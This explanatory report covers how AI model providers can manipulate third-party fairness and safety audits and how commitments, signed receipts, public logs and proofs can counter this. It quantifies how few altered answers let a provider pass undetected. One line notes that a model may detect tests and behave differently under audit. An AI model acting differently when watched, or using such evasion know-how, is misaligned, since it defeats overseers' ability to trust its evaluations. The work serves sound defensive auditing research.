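# Making third-party audits of AI models robust to provider manipulation

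## How an audit works and how a provider can manipulate it

An audit of an AI model is an independent test of its behaviour against stated expectations, meant to hold the company behind it to account. Lenders use AI models to decide on loans, social media platforms use them to remove posts, and public authorities use them to look for benefit fraud. European Union law increasingly calls for outside assessment of the riskier systems. An outside auditor can seldom inspect the model itself. Instead, she sends it questions and computes a figure from the answers, such as how often it refuses loans to women and to men. The answers reach her through the company she is auditing, which has a stake in the result and can change them before she sees them. Most of the formal work on preventing or detecting such manipulation concerns models that answer only yes or no, where the basic ideas are easiest to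 see.

### The three parties and the two models

The provider is the company or body that runs the model and answers the auditor's questions. It may have built the model or be one link in a longer supply chain. The users are the people the model serves or affects, including those who never query it, such as applicants whose files a bank feeds into it. The auditor may be a regulator, an auditing firm, a journalist or a group of users. According to *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot's doctoral thesis on deceptive providers, the provider earns more when its model seems more accurate to users, while the auditor wants to know how well the model treats users and whether it treats some groups worse than others.

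The best evidence would be users' own records of what they asked and what they received. Privacy and cost usually make those records unavailable, so the auditor queries the model directly. In a black-box audit, she can choose any input and see the answer, but she can't see the model's parameters or training data. Auditors rarely choose this arrangement, but they have no alternative when a third party controls the machine. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) points out that black-box methods do have the advantage of working on any model, whatever is inside it.

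*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) describes an audit in three steps. First, the auditor sends the provider an audit set, which is a finite list of inputs. The provider then computes the answers with the model its users get, and may alter them before sending them back. Finally, the auditor judges the answers it receives. An audit therefore involves both the users' model and the auditor's model, which gives the answers the auditor sees. If the provider is honest, the two are the same. If not, the auditor's model doesn't have to be a separate program. It can be just a list of altered answers, one for each input.

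The auditor wants to know whether the model she audits is fair and whether it is the same model that users get. She can answer the first question directly from her data, but not the second, because she has never seen the users' model. Nearly every method for making audits robust is an attempt to provide evidence that the two models are the same or different.

Surprise would help an auditor, but it is often not possible. According to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify platforms before an audit. Their analysis assumes the worst case for the auditor, in which the provider recognises every audit question and receives them all at once. Sending the questions one at a time makes manipulation harder, because the provider must commit to its early answers before it knows the later questions.

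### The demographic parity gap

Most formal results in this field measure unfairness by the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Suppose an auditor sends a lender's model 400 loan applications, half from group A and half from group B, and will tolerate a gap of up to 0.05.

| | Applications | Approved by the users' model | Rate | Approved in the answers sent to the auditor | Rate |
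|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 120 | 60% | 100 | 50% |
| Group B | 200 | 90 | 45% | 90 | 45% |
| Gap | | | 0.15 | | 0.05 |

The users' model fails the audit with a gap of 0.15. The lender can pass by changing 20 approvals in group A to refusals before it sends the answers to the auditor. Real applicants notice nothing, because the lender still decides their cases with the users' model.

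Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call demographic parity the easiest fairness measure to manipulate, because it depends only on the model's decisions and not on whether they are correct. The lender in the example can pick its 20 approvals at random, since whether those applicants would have repaid doesn't affect the gap. Equalised odds, another common measure, compares the groups only among people with the same true outcome, for instance those who did repay. To fake it, the provider has to take true outcomes into account when choosing whose answers to alter. To measure it, the auditor has to know who repaid, and she often does not. To manipulate either measure, the provider needs to know which group an applicant belongs to, which it can read from the file or guess from something like a name.

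An auditor can apply the measure to a large language model when she can reduce its text to a yes or no. For example, she could ask the model whether to interview a candidate, send it the same CV under men's and women's names, and count how often it recommends an interview for each group. But much of what auditors want to know about these models doesn't take the form of yes-or-no answers.

### Four kinds of manipulation

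Here, manipulation means any act by the provider that makes the audit show a model or behaviour that users do not get. The lender above did this by altering its answers during the audit. Le Merrer and Tredan compare this to the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which cars detected when they were being tested and lowered their emissions during the test.

A provider can also answer every question honestly and change the model after the audit. A careful provider will make sure the new model gives the same answers to the audit questions, in case the auditor repeats them. Models with many parameters have enough freedom to reproduce a limited set of past answers while behaving quite differently everywhere else.

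A provider can doctor the material it gives the auditor, whether that is a sample of decisions, training data or explanations of individual decisions. Le Merrer and Tredan cite a result by Fukuchi and colleagues showing that a provider asked for a representative sample of its data can select one that passes the fairness test. The auditor cannot tell this sample from an honest one, even if she knows the true distribution of the data. A provider that knows the audit questions in advance can also fit its model to them, so that the model does well on those questions without improving on others.

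A model that changes its own behaviour when it detects a test poses a different problem, because it may mislead its provider as much as the auditor.

A provider may manipulate an audit to save money as well as to pass a fairness test. Large models are expensive to run, and Godinot notes that a provider can save money by serving a compressed or otherwise altered model while advertising the full one. This may be the more common temptation for providers of large language models, who could give the auditor the full model and paying users the cheaper one without intending to hide a bias.

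### Documented cases

There is less public evidence that providers have done any of this than there is theory about how they could. Three cases cited in the literature all concern Meta (called Facebook until late 2021), and they differ considerably in what is known about intent.

Intent is best documented in the case of Meta's Ad Library, a public, keyword-searchable database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to see how many scam advertisements Meta carried. Reuters (2025) reviewed internal documents in which Meta's staff described these searches as a "simple test" of the company's work against scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Ad Library users in Japan used most to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. They wanted such content to be "not findable" for "regulators,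 investigators, and journalists". According to one memo, the searches found fewer than 100 scam advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta then used the method in other countries, with a keyword list for each that was "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about the clean-up, since staff removed the advertisements from the platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point, because users did not keep seeing the particular advertisements that regulators could no longer find. But Meta aimed the clean-up at the searches it expected from regulators, so what they found was no longer a fair sample of the platform. Meta had fitted its system to audit questions it knew in advance, and described that purpose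 in its own documents. The case involves a search tool for advertisements, not the answers of an AI model.

The second case is an error in a large dataset that Facebook gave academics through a programme called Social Science One. The dataset covered the links that people shared and clicked on the platform. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* reported that it included only about half of Facebook's US users, those whose activity on political pages made their leanings visible, and that researchers had been using it for two years. According to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*, one of these researchers, Giglietto, found the error by comparing the dataset with figures on top posts that Facebook had published. Facebook blamed a technical error and apologised. The Independent reported that one researcher apparently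 suspected the company of undermining the research on purpose.

Nobody has shown that Facebook introduced the error deliberately, and the best available evidence suggests it did not. In *Addendum to: Research note*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated one of their earlier analyses on the corrected data, and their estimate of the share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was. A company doctoring data to protect its reputation would be unlikely to introduce such an error, although a re-analysis of one measure cannot establish motive.

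In the third case, the provider changed its model during a study. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election, Guess and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on Facebook. Some users got a feed in reverse chronological order, and the rest kept Facebook's algorithmic feed. The algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm in the same period to hold back false claims of voter fraud, and that the published study did not report them. Using a different dataset, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of all news views fell by around 24% while the changes could have been in force. They concede that their analysis does not cover exactly the same period as the experiment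 and measures untrustworthiness differently. Still, a good part of the reported benefit may have come from a version of the algorithm that users had for only a few months.

Bagchi and colleagues do not accuse Meta of gaming the study, but they write that platforms could conceivably change their algorithms to look better when they know researchers are watching. Meta had announced the changes publicly, and it told the editor of *Science*, which published the experiment, that it had been forthcoming about them. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the study's independent rapporteur said the researchers had not discussed the matter widely. The original researchers replied that their results had always been relative to the algorithm in use at the time. This record contains no evidence that Meta meant to distort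 the results, but the changes damaged the study regardless of intent, so auditors have reason to want proof of which model they tested even from a provider they trust.

No provider in the three cases answered an auditor's questions with one AI model and its users' questions with another. The argument for guarding against this rests more on how easily a provider could do it than on precedent.

### How few answers a provider must alter

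*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) derives the minimum number of answers a provider must change to pass the audit. The true gap on the audit set is d, the tolerance is t, and the smaller group has n_min questions.

If the provider turns one yes into a no in the favoured group, that group's rate falls by 1 divided by the size of the group. If it turns one no into a yes in the other group, that group's rate rises by 1 divided by the size of that group. One change affects only one group, so it narrows the gap by at most 1/n_min. The provider has to narrow the gap by d − t in all. The number m of altered answers must therefore satisfy

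m ≥ (d − t) × n_min,

rounded up to a whole number. In the lender's case this gives (0.15 − 0.05) × 200 = 20, the number of approvals that it changed. The provider can reach the minimum exactly, because the smaller group always contains enough answers of the kind that it needs to flip. The one exception arises when the tolerance is so tight that a single flip can carry the gap past it in the opposite direction.

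A provider can hide a small excess by altering very few answers. With 400 questions split evenly between the groups and a true gap only 0.01 above the tolerance, it needs to alter 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers, or half a per cent of the audit set. Uneven groups reduce the number further. If group B supplied only 40 of the 400 applications, the lender could close its excess of 0.10 with 4 changes instead of 20. A larger audit set increases the number of answers the provider must alter, but with evenly split groups the altered share stays at half of d − t.

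The same reasoning applies to any measure that averages yes-or-no scores, including many safety tests of large language models. Suppose a model complies with 3% of 1,000 harmful requests and the limit is 1%. Replacing a compliant answer with a refusal lowers the rate by 0.1 percentage points, so the provider needs to replace 20 answers. The provider has no smaller group to exploit here, but 20 is still only 2% of the answers.

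### What spot checks can catch

The obvious countermeasure is to include canaries, which are questions for which the auditor already has independent evidence of the honest answer. The evidence might come from people she pays to label the input, or from the provider's ordinary public service, if she can query it without revealing that she is the auditor. She compares the provider's answers with her evidence, and one mismatch exposes the manipulation.

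Suppose that the provider has altered a fraction f of the answers and cannot tell which questions are canaries. A single check then lands on an altered answer with probability f and misses with probability 1 − f. If the checks are independent, all k of them miss with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

For an evenly split audit set of 400 questions, the formula gives these chances of catching the provider:

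| Altered answers | Gap hidden | 10 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 5% | 22% | 39% | 598 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 40% | 92% | 99% | 59 |
| 80 | 0.40 | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14 |

Spot checks work well only when the provider has altered many answers. The 598 in the top row exceeds the size of the audit set because the formula allows the same question to be drawn more than once. An auditor who never repeats a question needs to check 311 of the 400 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two altered answers. But if she had independent evidence on that many questions, she would hardly need the provider's answers.

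The figures are also optimistic, because a provider that recognises a canary will not alter that answer. Godinot and colleagues allow for this by multiplying f by q, the probability that a canary stays indistinguishable from the other questions. If the provider can spot half of the canaries, q is 0.5, and the 59 checks in the middle row become 119. They consider adding canaries often impractical or too costly, because each one requires outside evidence. The alternative is to raise f by making the provider alter more answers.

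The formula assumes that an honest provider always gives the answer the auditor expects, but a large language model that samples its words at random can give different answers to the same question. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. The auditor has to restrict her canaries to questions on which the honest model's answer is stable, or compare many answers statistically, and she will sometimes accuse an honest provider.

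### Why the provider's explanations do not help

An auditor who cannot trust a model's answers might ask for the reasons behind them. Explanation tools show which features most influenced a decision, or give a simple rule that reproduces it. If a protected attribute such as sex or race appears among the reasons, the auditor has found bias. But the provider runs the tool and can alter an explanation as easily as an answer.

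In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues described fairwashing, in which a provider gives a misleading explanation of how it makes decisions. The provider looks for a simple model that agrees with the real one on most decisions. Many such models usually exist, and some look much fairer than the real one. The provider presents one of these as its explanation, and nearly every decision the auditor examines will fit it. Researchers now also use "fairwashing" more broadly for any manipulation that makes an unfair model pass as fair.

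A provider can give a false explanation even more easily when it has to explain only a single decision. Le Merrer and Tredan called this the bouncer problem in a 2020 article. A nightclub bouncer who turns a guest away because of her skin colour can tell her that her shoes break the dress code. She cannot refute this, because she has only one refusal to examine and the reason is consistent with it. Similarly, for any one refused applicant, a provider can construct a rule that refuses that applicant without mentioning the protected attribute.

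The guest could catch the bouncer by finding someone he admitted in the same shoes. An auditor can likewise collect many explanations and look for contradictions, but Le Merrer and Tredan cite a proof that auditing explanations through queries alone takes impractically many queries. They also conclude more generally that each additional thing the auditor accepts from the provider, such as an explanation, a description of the model or a sample of training data, can make her test more efficient but also gives the provider one more thing to falsify. They therefore want any such disclosure to come with a way to verify it without relying on the provider's word.

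## Committing to a model and signing its answers

A provider can give the auditor one answer and a user another because nothing ties the two answers together. Commitments and digital signatures can link them. Before the audit, the provider publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes its model without revealing it. It then signs every answer, whether the auditor or a user asked the question. If two answers later conflict, the provider cannot deny having given either. The method requires little computation and works on any kind of model, but it does not by itself show that the committed model computed a given answer.

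### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Two files could in principle share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256. An auditor who has kept the hash of a model file can later tell whether the provider is showing her the same file.

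A plain hash does not always keep a secret. Suppose a lender publishes the hash of its approval threshold, a credit score from 300 to 850. A competitor can hash all 551 possible scores and see which one matches. To prevent this, the lender adds a long random number to the data before hashing:

commitment = H(data, random number).

The competitor can no longer test her guesses, because she would have to guess the random number too. To open the commitment, the lender reveals the data and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires a commitment to be hiding, meaning it gives away nothing about the data, and binding, meaning nobody can feasibly open it to reveal different data.

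*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) compares a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope: outsiders cannot read the document, and its author cannot swap it for another. Unlike an envelope, a commitment needs no guarding, and anyone can copy or publish it. But the provider can still commit to nonsense, or destroy the random number needed to open the commitment. When the commitment is due to be opened, everyone will see that the provider has misbehaved, but not how. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then punish the provider and assume the worst about the missing contents, much as US courts may do when a party destroys evidence.

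To sign its answers, the provider generates a pair of keys, one private and one public. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature on a message. Anyone can then check the signature with the public key, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, so users can't forge one and the provider can't deny having signed the message. The auditor must also know that the public key belongs to the provider. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signing protocol for large language models in which the signer publishes its public keys at a standard web address. Guan warns that finding a key there is not a reason to trust it, so whoever checks the signature must decide separately which signers to trust.

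### The visa lottery proposal

Kroll and colleagues designed their scheme for authorities and companies that make automated decisions by rules they keep partly secret. Their main example is the US diversity visa lottery, which grants 50,000 green cards a year. Some applicants suspect the State Department of favouring particular people, and programming errors led it to announce wrong results at first in the lottery for the 2012 fiscal year. Publishing the software would not let anyone repeat a draw to check it, because the program takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system. Publishing the applications would violate the privacy of the many applicants who do not want anyone to know they applied.

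Instead, Kroll and colleagues want the department to publish a commitment to its software in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, long before the draw. It would also publish a commitment to the applications. A court could later order the department to open both commitments and could check that the committed software, run on the committed applications, produces the announced winners. They call the goal procedural regularity, meaning that the authority applies the same announced rules in every case. They note that the rules may still be bad. The scheme also doesn't stop the department from adding fake applications and handing any that win to people of its choice.

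Related proposals apply commitments to state surveillance. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, judges, police and companies publish commitments to surveillance actions that they must keep secret from the target. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes public records that prevent a government from back-dating its secret decisions.

### Adding signed receipts

Unlike a lottery, whose single outcome many people see, an AI model gives millions of answers, each to one person. More recent designs therefore give each user a signed receipt for her answer. The audit procedure below combines these receipts with a public commitment.

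1. The provider assembles a package of everything that turns an input into an answer, including the model's weights, preprocessing code, thresholds, business rules and version number. It computes a commitment c to the package. It must do this before it sees the audit questions, or it could commit to a model that it built to pass them.
2. It enters c in a dated public log.
3. It answers each question, whoever asks it, and signs the answer together with c, the input and the time.
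4. The auditor and the users check the signature, the time and the log entry as soon as an answer arrives. If all three are in order, they keep the signed answer as a receipt.
5. Anyone who obtains two receipts with the same commitment and the same input but different answers can publish them as proof of misconduct.
6. If someone disputes a single answer, a trusted party such as a court orders the provider to open c, runs the package on the disputed input and compares the result with the signed answer.

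Users may also have reason to cheat. A rejected loan applicant could alter her record of the exchange to make the lender look dishonest. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) therefore has both sides sign. The user signs her question, and the provider answers only if the signature is valid. The provider then signs the question and answer together, and the user sends the auditor a hash of the whole exchange. The auditor learns nothing about the exchange from the hash, but she can detect whether either side later changes its record. If a later check fails, either side can show the auditor the signed record, and she can tell who is at fault.

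*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) adds the training data to the receipt. The user's receipt contains commitments to the training data, the model, her question and the answer, along with the signatures of the parties that supplied them. She can demand an audit of her answer long afterwards, and if any party then supplies different data or a different model, the protocol identifies that party. Users store the receipts, so the system does not have to keep a record for every answer.

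For each answer, OATH adds two signatures, two signature checks, one hash and one more exchange of messages. Franzese and colleagues report a delay of 0.23 seconds per question for every model they tested. FairProof, an earlier method that gives the user a cryptographic proof with each answer, took 236 seconds for a network with only 130 parameters. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of signatures, because an OATH user depends on a later audit for the guarantee that a FairProof user gets at once.

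### What each piece of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment in a dated log | The provider cannot replace the package it sealed on that date without someone noticing | Whether the package is complete, or in use |
| Signed answer | The provider gave this answer to this input and named c as the source | Whether the package behind c computed the answer |
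| Two conflicting signed answers | At least one of them did not come from the package behind c | Which one, and why the provider gave it |
| Opened commitment and a re-run | Whether the package gives the signed answer | All the answers that nobody re-runs |

People are most likely to overestimate what a signed answer proves. A lender can commit to a fair model, run an unfair one, and sign every decision of the unfair model under the fair model's commitment. Guan states that a valid signature does not prove which weights produced an answer, or that the provider added no hidden prompt. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for records of AI decisions, also warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false report or leave events out. The signature is still useful here because it ties the lender to a specific false statement, which can be held against the lender if a court opens the commitment.

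Comparing a user's receipt with an auditor's doesn't require a court, but conflicting receipts prove misconduct only if the package always gives the same answer to the same input. They also don't show who got the false answer, but re-running the package does. If the package reproduces the user's answer, the provider doctored the audit. If it reproduces the auditor's, the provider has been serving users something else, perhaps a cheaper model.

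### Catching two altered answers in 400

As the previous section showed, a lender whose true demographic parity gap is 0.01 above the tolerance can pass an audit of 400 questions, split evenly between the two groups, by altering 2 answers. Suppose the lender signs all 400 answers, and the auditor then repeats 50 of the questions, chosen at random, through ordinary accounts. By the spot-check formula, she has about a 22% chance of catching at least one altered answer.

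The signatures let the auditor prove a contradiction to others once she finds one, though they don't improve these odds. She holds two signed statements that cannot both be true, and she can show them to people who have no reason to trust her. Without the signatures, the lender could say that she had made a mistake or invented the second answer. She also doesn't need to know the correct answer, which she would need for a canary checked against human labels.

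Because anyone can verify a receipt, different groups can pool theirs. If ten consumer groups each asked 50 questions drawn independently at random from the audit set, the chance of at least one hit would rise to about 92%. The auditor could give them the audit set once the provider had answered it.

The calculation assumes that the lender treats the ordinary accounts like any others. But the lender has seen all 400 questions, so it can store its altered answers and give them again to anyone who repeats an audit question. No two receipts will then conflict, and only opening the commitment exposes the deception. The lender sealed the package before it knew the questions, so the package cannot contain the stored answers, and a re-run would give the true answers.

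Some services are also much easier to re-ask than others. Anyone can open an account with a chatbot and repeat a question. To re-ask a lender, the auditor would have to file loan applications for people who do not exist or have not applied. Franzese and colleagues assume that applicants don't file such applications, because they face legal liability for false information. An auditor would need explicit legal permission to file them.

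### Different commitments for different people

The provider could give the auditor and users different commitments. Each set of receipts would then be consistent, and a conflict between the two would prove nothing. A single public log, where everyone looks up the same entry, would prevent this.

Web security offers a precedent. A browser relies on certificates to confirm that it has reached the real website, and an attacker with a wrongly issued certificate can impersonate the site. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) describes how Certificate Transparency addressed this with public logs of all issued certificates. Website owners check the logs for certificates wrongly issued in their name. The logs are append-only, so an operator can't delete or change entries unnoticed.

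Hashes make this possible. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash is left, which stands for the whole log. It can then prove to anyone that an entry is in the log by supplying the hashes needed to compute the final hash from that entry, about 20 for a log of a million entries. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order.

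Neither proof helps if the operator keeps two logs and shows them to different people. Somebody has to compare what different people see to detect this, so Google's claim that a public log makes such split views impossible, reported in Slashdot's *Open Source Coalition Announces 'Model-Signing' with Sigstore*, is too strong. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which describes a log of signed records for AI audits, excludes split logs from its guarantees unless there is an outside observer. Regulators, user groups and newspapers could be observers by regularly publishing the top hash they have received. A commitment printed in a newspaper, which Kroll and colleagues mention as an option, already has this protection because all readers get the same notice.

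### Rules outside the commitment

A lender could commit to its model's weights and then use a separate program to refuse applicants from certain postcodes. To close this gap, the signature should cover the final decision the applicant receives, not just the model's score. If the lender left the postcode rule out of the committed package, a re-run will approve an applicant whose signed decision was a refusal. The lender then has to explain the difference, so it has good reason to include every rule from the start.

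A commitment to a large language model has to cover many things. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) has the provider commit to the weights, the number formats, any hidden prompts and the rule for randomly picking each word. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), which describes an open network of machines that run AI models, adds the software that runs the model and the types of hardware it may run on.

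A question often passes through other companies' systems before it reaches the model, and these may add instructions or remove text. The user's receipt would then show a question that the model never received. Guan has each intermediary sign a statement of the form "I received a question with this hash and passed on one with that hash". Together, these statements connect the user's question to the one the model received and show that a trusted party made each change, but they don't show that the change was reasonable.

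Providers can also leave things out without bad intent. Kroll and colleagues give the example of US voting machines. Many jurisdictions require certified software, but some have used updated, uncertified versions in elections because they wanted new features or bug fixes.

### Personalised and random answers

Two users who ask the same question may legitimately get different answers because the system takes their location or history into account. A dishonest provider could use this to explain away any conflict between receipts, unless the input covered by each receipt includes everything that affects the answer. The provider could include a commitment to the user's profile, which keeps the profile private until a dispute arises. Conflicts will then be rarer, because two receipts can conflict only if the profiles match as well as the questions. To re-ask a question, an auditor needs accounts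 with the same profile, or else has to rely on opening the commitment.

Random choices raise a similar difficulty. Kroll and colleagues recommend that the program compute all its random numbers from one short starting value, the seed, so that anyone with the seed can repeat the decision exactly. But a provider that chooses the seed can try many and keep the one that gives the answer it wants. They therefore recommend mixing several ingredients, such as a number from a trusted third party, a number that the provider committed to in advance, and an identifier of the case that the provider cannot change. Even then, the provider may be able to steer the results by changing the order in which it takes the cases, so it may have to commit to the order too. In one real example of a compromised random draw, a US court convicted a lottery association employee who had put software on the computer that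 controlled the draw and used what he learned to buy winning tickets.

Under OATH's simpler rule, the user and the provider generate the random number together so that neither controls it. This largely solves the problem for a yes-or-no classifier. But a large language model can give different text even with the same seed (see the next section), so two different texts are weaker evidence than two different loan decisions.

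### Frequent updates

If the provider updates its model after the audit, users' receipts will carry a different commitment from the auditor's. That difference doesn't show whether the provider improved its model or retired an audited version that it never meant to keep. Some systems change after every decision because they learn from each new case. Kroll and colleagues observe that any disclosure about such a system is out of date as soon as it appears.

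A log makes updates visible, though it cannot stop them. It has to record when each version was in use. A regulator can then see how long the audited version stayed in use, and can decide that the audit result expires when the provider withdraws that version. With these dates, a single receipt is evidence of misconduct if it names a version that the provider had already withdrawn or not yet released. Providers often test two versions on different users at the same time, so they would also have to commit to the rule that assigns users to versions. They must keep old versions, because nobody can settle a dispute about last year's answer without the package in use at the time. In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, a contract for each model states how long the parties must retain evidence.

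### Questions that users never ask

Signed answers can conflict only when two people send the same input. Loan files are almost never identical, and chatbot users rarely repeat an auditor's question word for word. A provider that alters only its answers to the audit set could therefore sign every answer without ever producing a conflict.

One way around this is to check answers that users actually received. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* describes a public draw for choosing which answers to check. The parties log the receipts by a deadline, after which a public source releases a random number. Anyone can then hash each receipt together with that number and divide the result by the largest value it could take, which gives a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is below a published audit rate, an auditor checks the answer. A rate of 0.01, for example, selects about one receipt in a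 hundred. Nobody knows when a machine gives its answer whether that answer will be checked, and the network's operator can't secretly exempt some machines, because everyone can repeat the draw.

In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor asks her questions as an ordinary user and reveals who she is only after she has the answer. By then, the provider has also sent her a commitment to the model's intermediate results for that answer, so it cannot replace those results with better ones. Both designs avoid using a fixed audit set that the provider can recognise, but they need a way to check whether each chosen answer came from the committed model.

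### Missing receipts and private ones

A provider can avoid leaving evidence by not signing some of its answers. Guan lets the user require a receipt, so a service that cannot supply one has to return an error instead of an unsigned answer. In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, a job with no receipt goes to the dispute process instead of counting as one that the draw did not select. A provider may also claim that a thief used a stolen key to sign an embarrassing receipt. Treating signatures as valid until the provider reports the theft in the public log would deal with most such claims.

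Receipts can also expose the people who hold them, since a question may concern an illness or a debt. In OATH, users keep their questions and send the auditor only hashes. Each hash also covers the random number that the user and the provider generated together, so the auditor can't find the question by guessing. In Guan's protocol, users can add their own random number before hashing, but Guan leaves this optional so that the protocol works with existing software. Without the number, someone who sees the hash of a short or predictable question can try likely questions until one matches, the same trick that revealed the lender's threshold. An audit scheme would be safer if it required the number, because most users won't know they need it.

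In a dispute, the user still has to show her question to the court or regulator. If the auditor publishes two conflicting receipts, she reveals one of her audit questions to everyone and cannot use it again.

### Signed models and signed answers in use

Public logs of model versions already exist for downloadable models. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models of any size and format. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project's leaders came from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool can use Sigstore, a service that issues a certificate lasting just long enough to sign one model and stores the certificate and signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a company can watch the log to catch a rogue insider releasing models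 in its name. NVIDIA marks the signed models in its catalogue and tells users how to check them.

These signatures protect people who run a model on their own computers, since they can compare their file with the one in the log. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could enter a commitment in the same kind of log. That would give auditors a dated record of its versions, but outsiders still couldn't see which version was running.

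Signed answers are newer. In arguing for them, Guan cites a study by Zhang and colleagues of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known companies' models. Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the access points they tested failed a check of the model's identity. They called for official ways to confirm which model had answered. Guan has tested a prototype of his protocol, but only in simulation. The protocol would show which company signed an answer, but not which model produced it. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft internet specification that is not an adopted standard, defines a receipt that names the model and contains hashes of the question and the answer.

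A few services already issue signed receipts to their customers. Phala gives instructions for matching a receipt to the exact question sent and answer received. 0G's *Verifiable Execution* describes a network in which every provider signs its responses and customers can ask the network to check the signatures. NanoGPT's coverage is less complete, and it tells customers to look for a receipt on each reply because some types of request do not produce one. On 19 November 2026, it listed eight model options as affected by a block on requests that failed its verification check. All three services run models inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can attest which code and data they ran. This gives customers some evidence of what computed the answer, so they do not have to rely on the signature alone.

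## Proving that an answer came from the committed model

A provider can sign an answer that names the committed model as its source even if a different model produced it. To show that the committed model computed the answer, the provider can supply a mathematical proof or run the model on a processor that attests to what it ran. Alternatively, someone else who has the model can repeat the computation. These methods differ mainly in whom the auditor has to trust and how much extra computation they require.

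| Method | What the auditor checks | Whom she has to trust | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof about the secret model | Nobody with a stake in the answer, if the cryptography is sound | About 10 to 1,000 times the cost of the answer |
| Trusted execution environment | A report signed by the processor | The chip's manufacturer and everyone with physical access to the machine | Little |
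| Recomputation | Whether a second run agrees with the first | Whoever holds a copy of the model and re-runs it | One more pass through the model for each sampled answer |

### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can convince an auditor that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For the lender, the secret is its model, and the statement might be "the model behind commitment c refuses this application". Franzese and colleagues list three properties that such a proof must have:

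- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest provider can convince an honest auditor.
- Soundness: if it is false, even a provider that breaks every rule can't convince her, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the auditor learns nothing except that the statement is true, even if she breaks the rules herself.

Luck and colleagues require a stronger form of soundness, in which the provider must possess the model that makes the statement true. A proof that a fair model matching c merely exists would give little assurance, because some other model matching c may well exist mathematically even though nobody could ever find it.

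### Turning a model into equations

To prove anything about a model, the provider first writes the model's computation as a circuit, which is a long list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and −2 and inputs 4 and 5 computes 3 × 4 − 2 × 5 = 2, then applies a rule such as "replace negative numbers with zero", which leaves 2 unchanged. The circuit has an equation for each product, for the sum and for the rule. The provider commits to every number in the computation and then has to show that all the equations hold.

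The auditor doesn't go through the equations one at a time. In many systems she picks a random number r, and the provider proves that

e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + … = 0,

where each e is the difference between the two sides of one equation. If every equation holds, the sum is zero whatever r is. If even one fails, the sum is a polynomial in r that is not zero everywhere, and with a million equations it can be zero for fewer than a million values of r. The auditor picks r from something like 2^128 possibilities, after the provider has committed to its numbers, so a false computation has practically no chance of passing.

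A proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce, because the provider does cryptographic work for every elementary step of the model's computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the typical overhead at a thousandfold or more.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. AI models normally compute with floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of digits and a scale. To fit the model into a circuit, the provider has to convert these to whole numbers and approximate functions such as exponentials. The proof then covers only this rounded copy of the model. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) object in *TOPLOC* that the conversion lowers the model's quality and rules out the fast software that providers normally use. If a provider proves claims about the copy but serves the original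 to users, the auditor needs to know how often the two disagree, because the proof doesn't cover the original.

### What providers can prove

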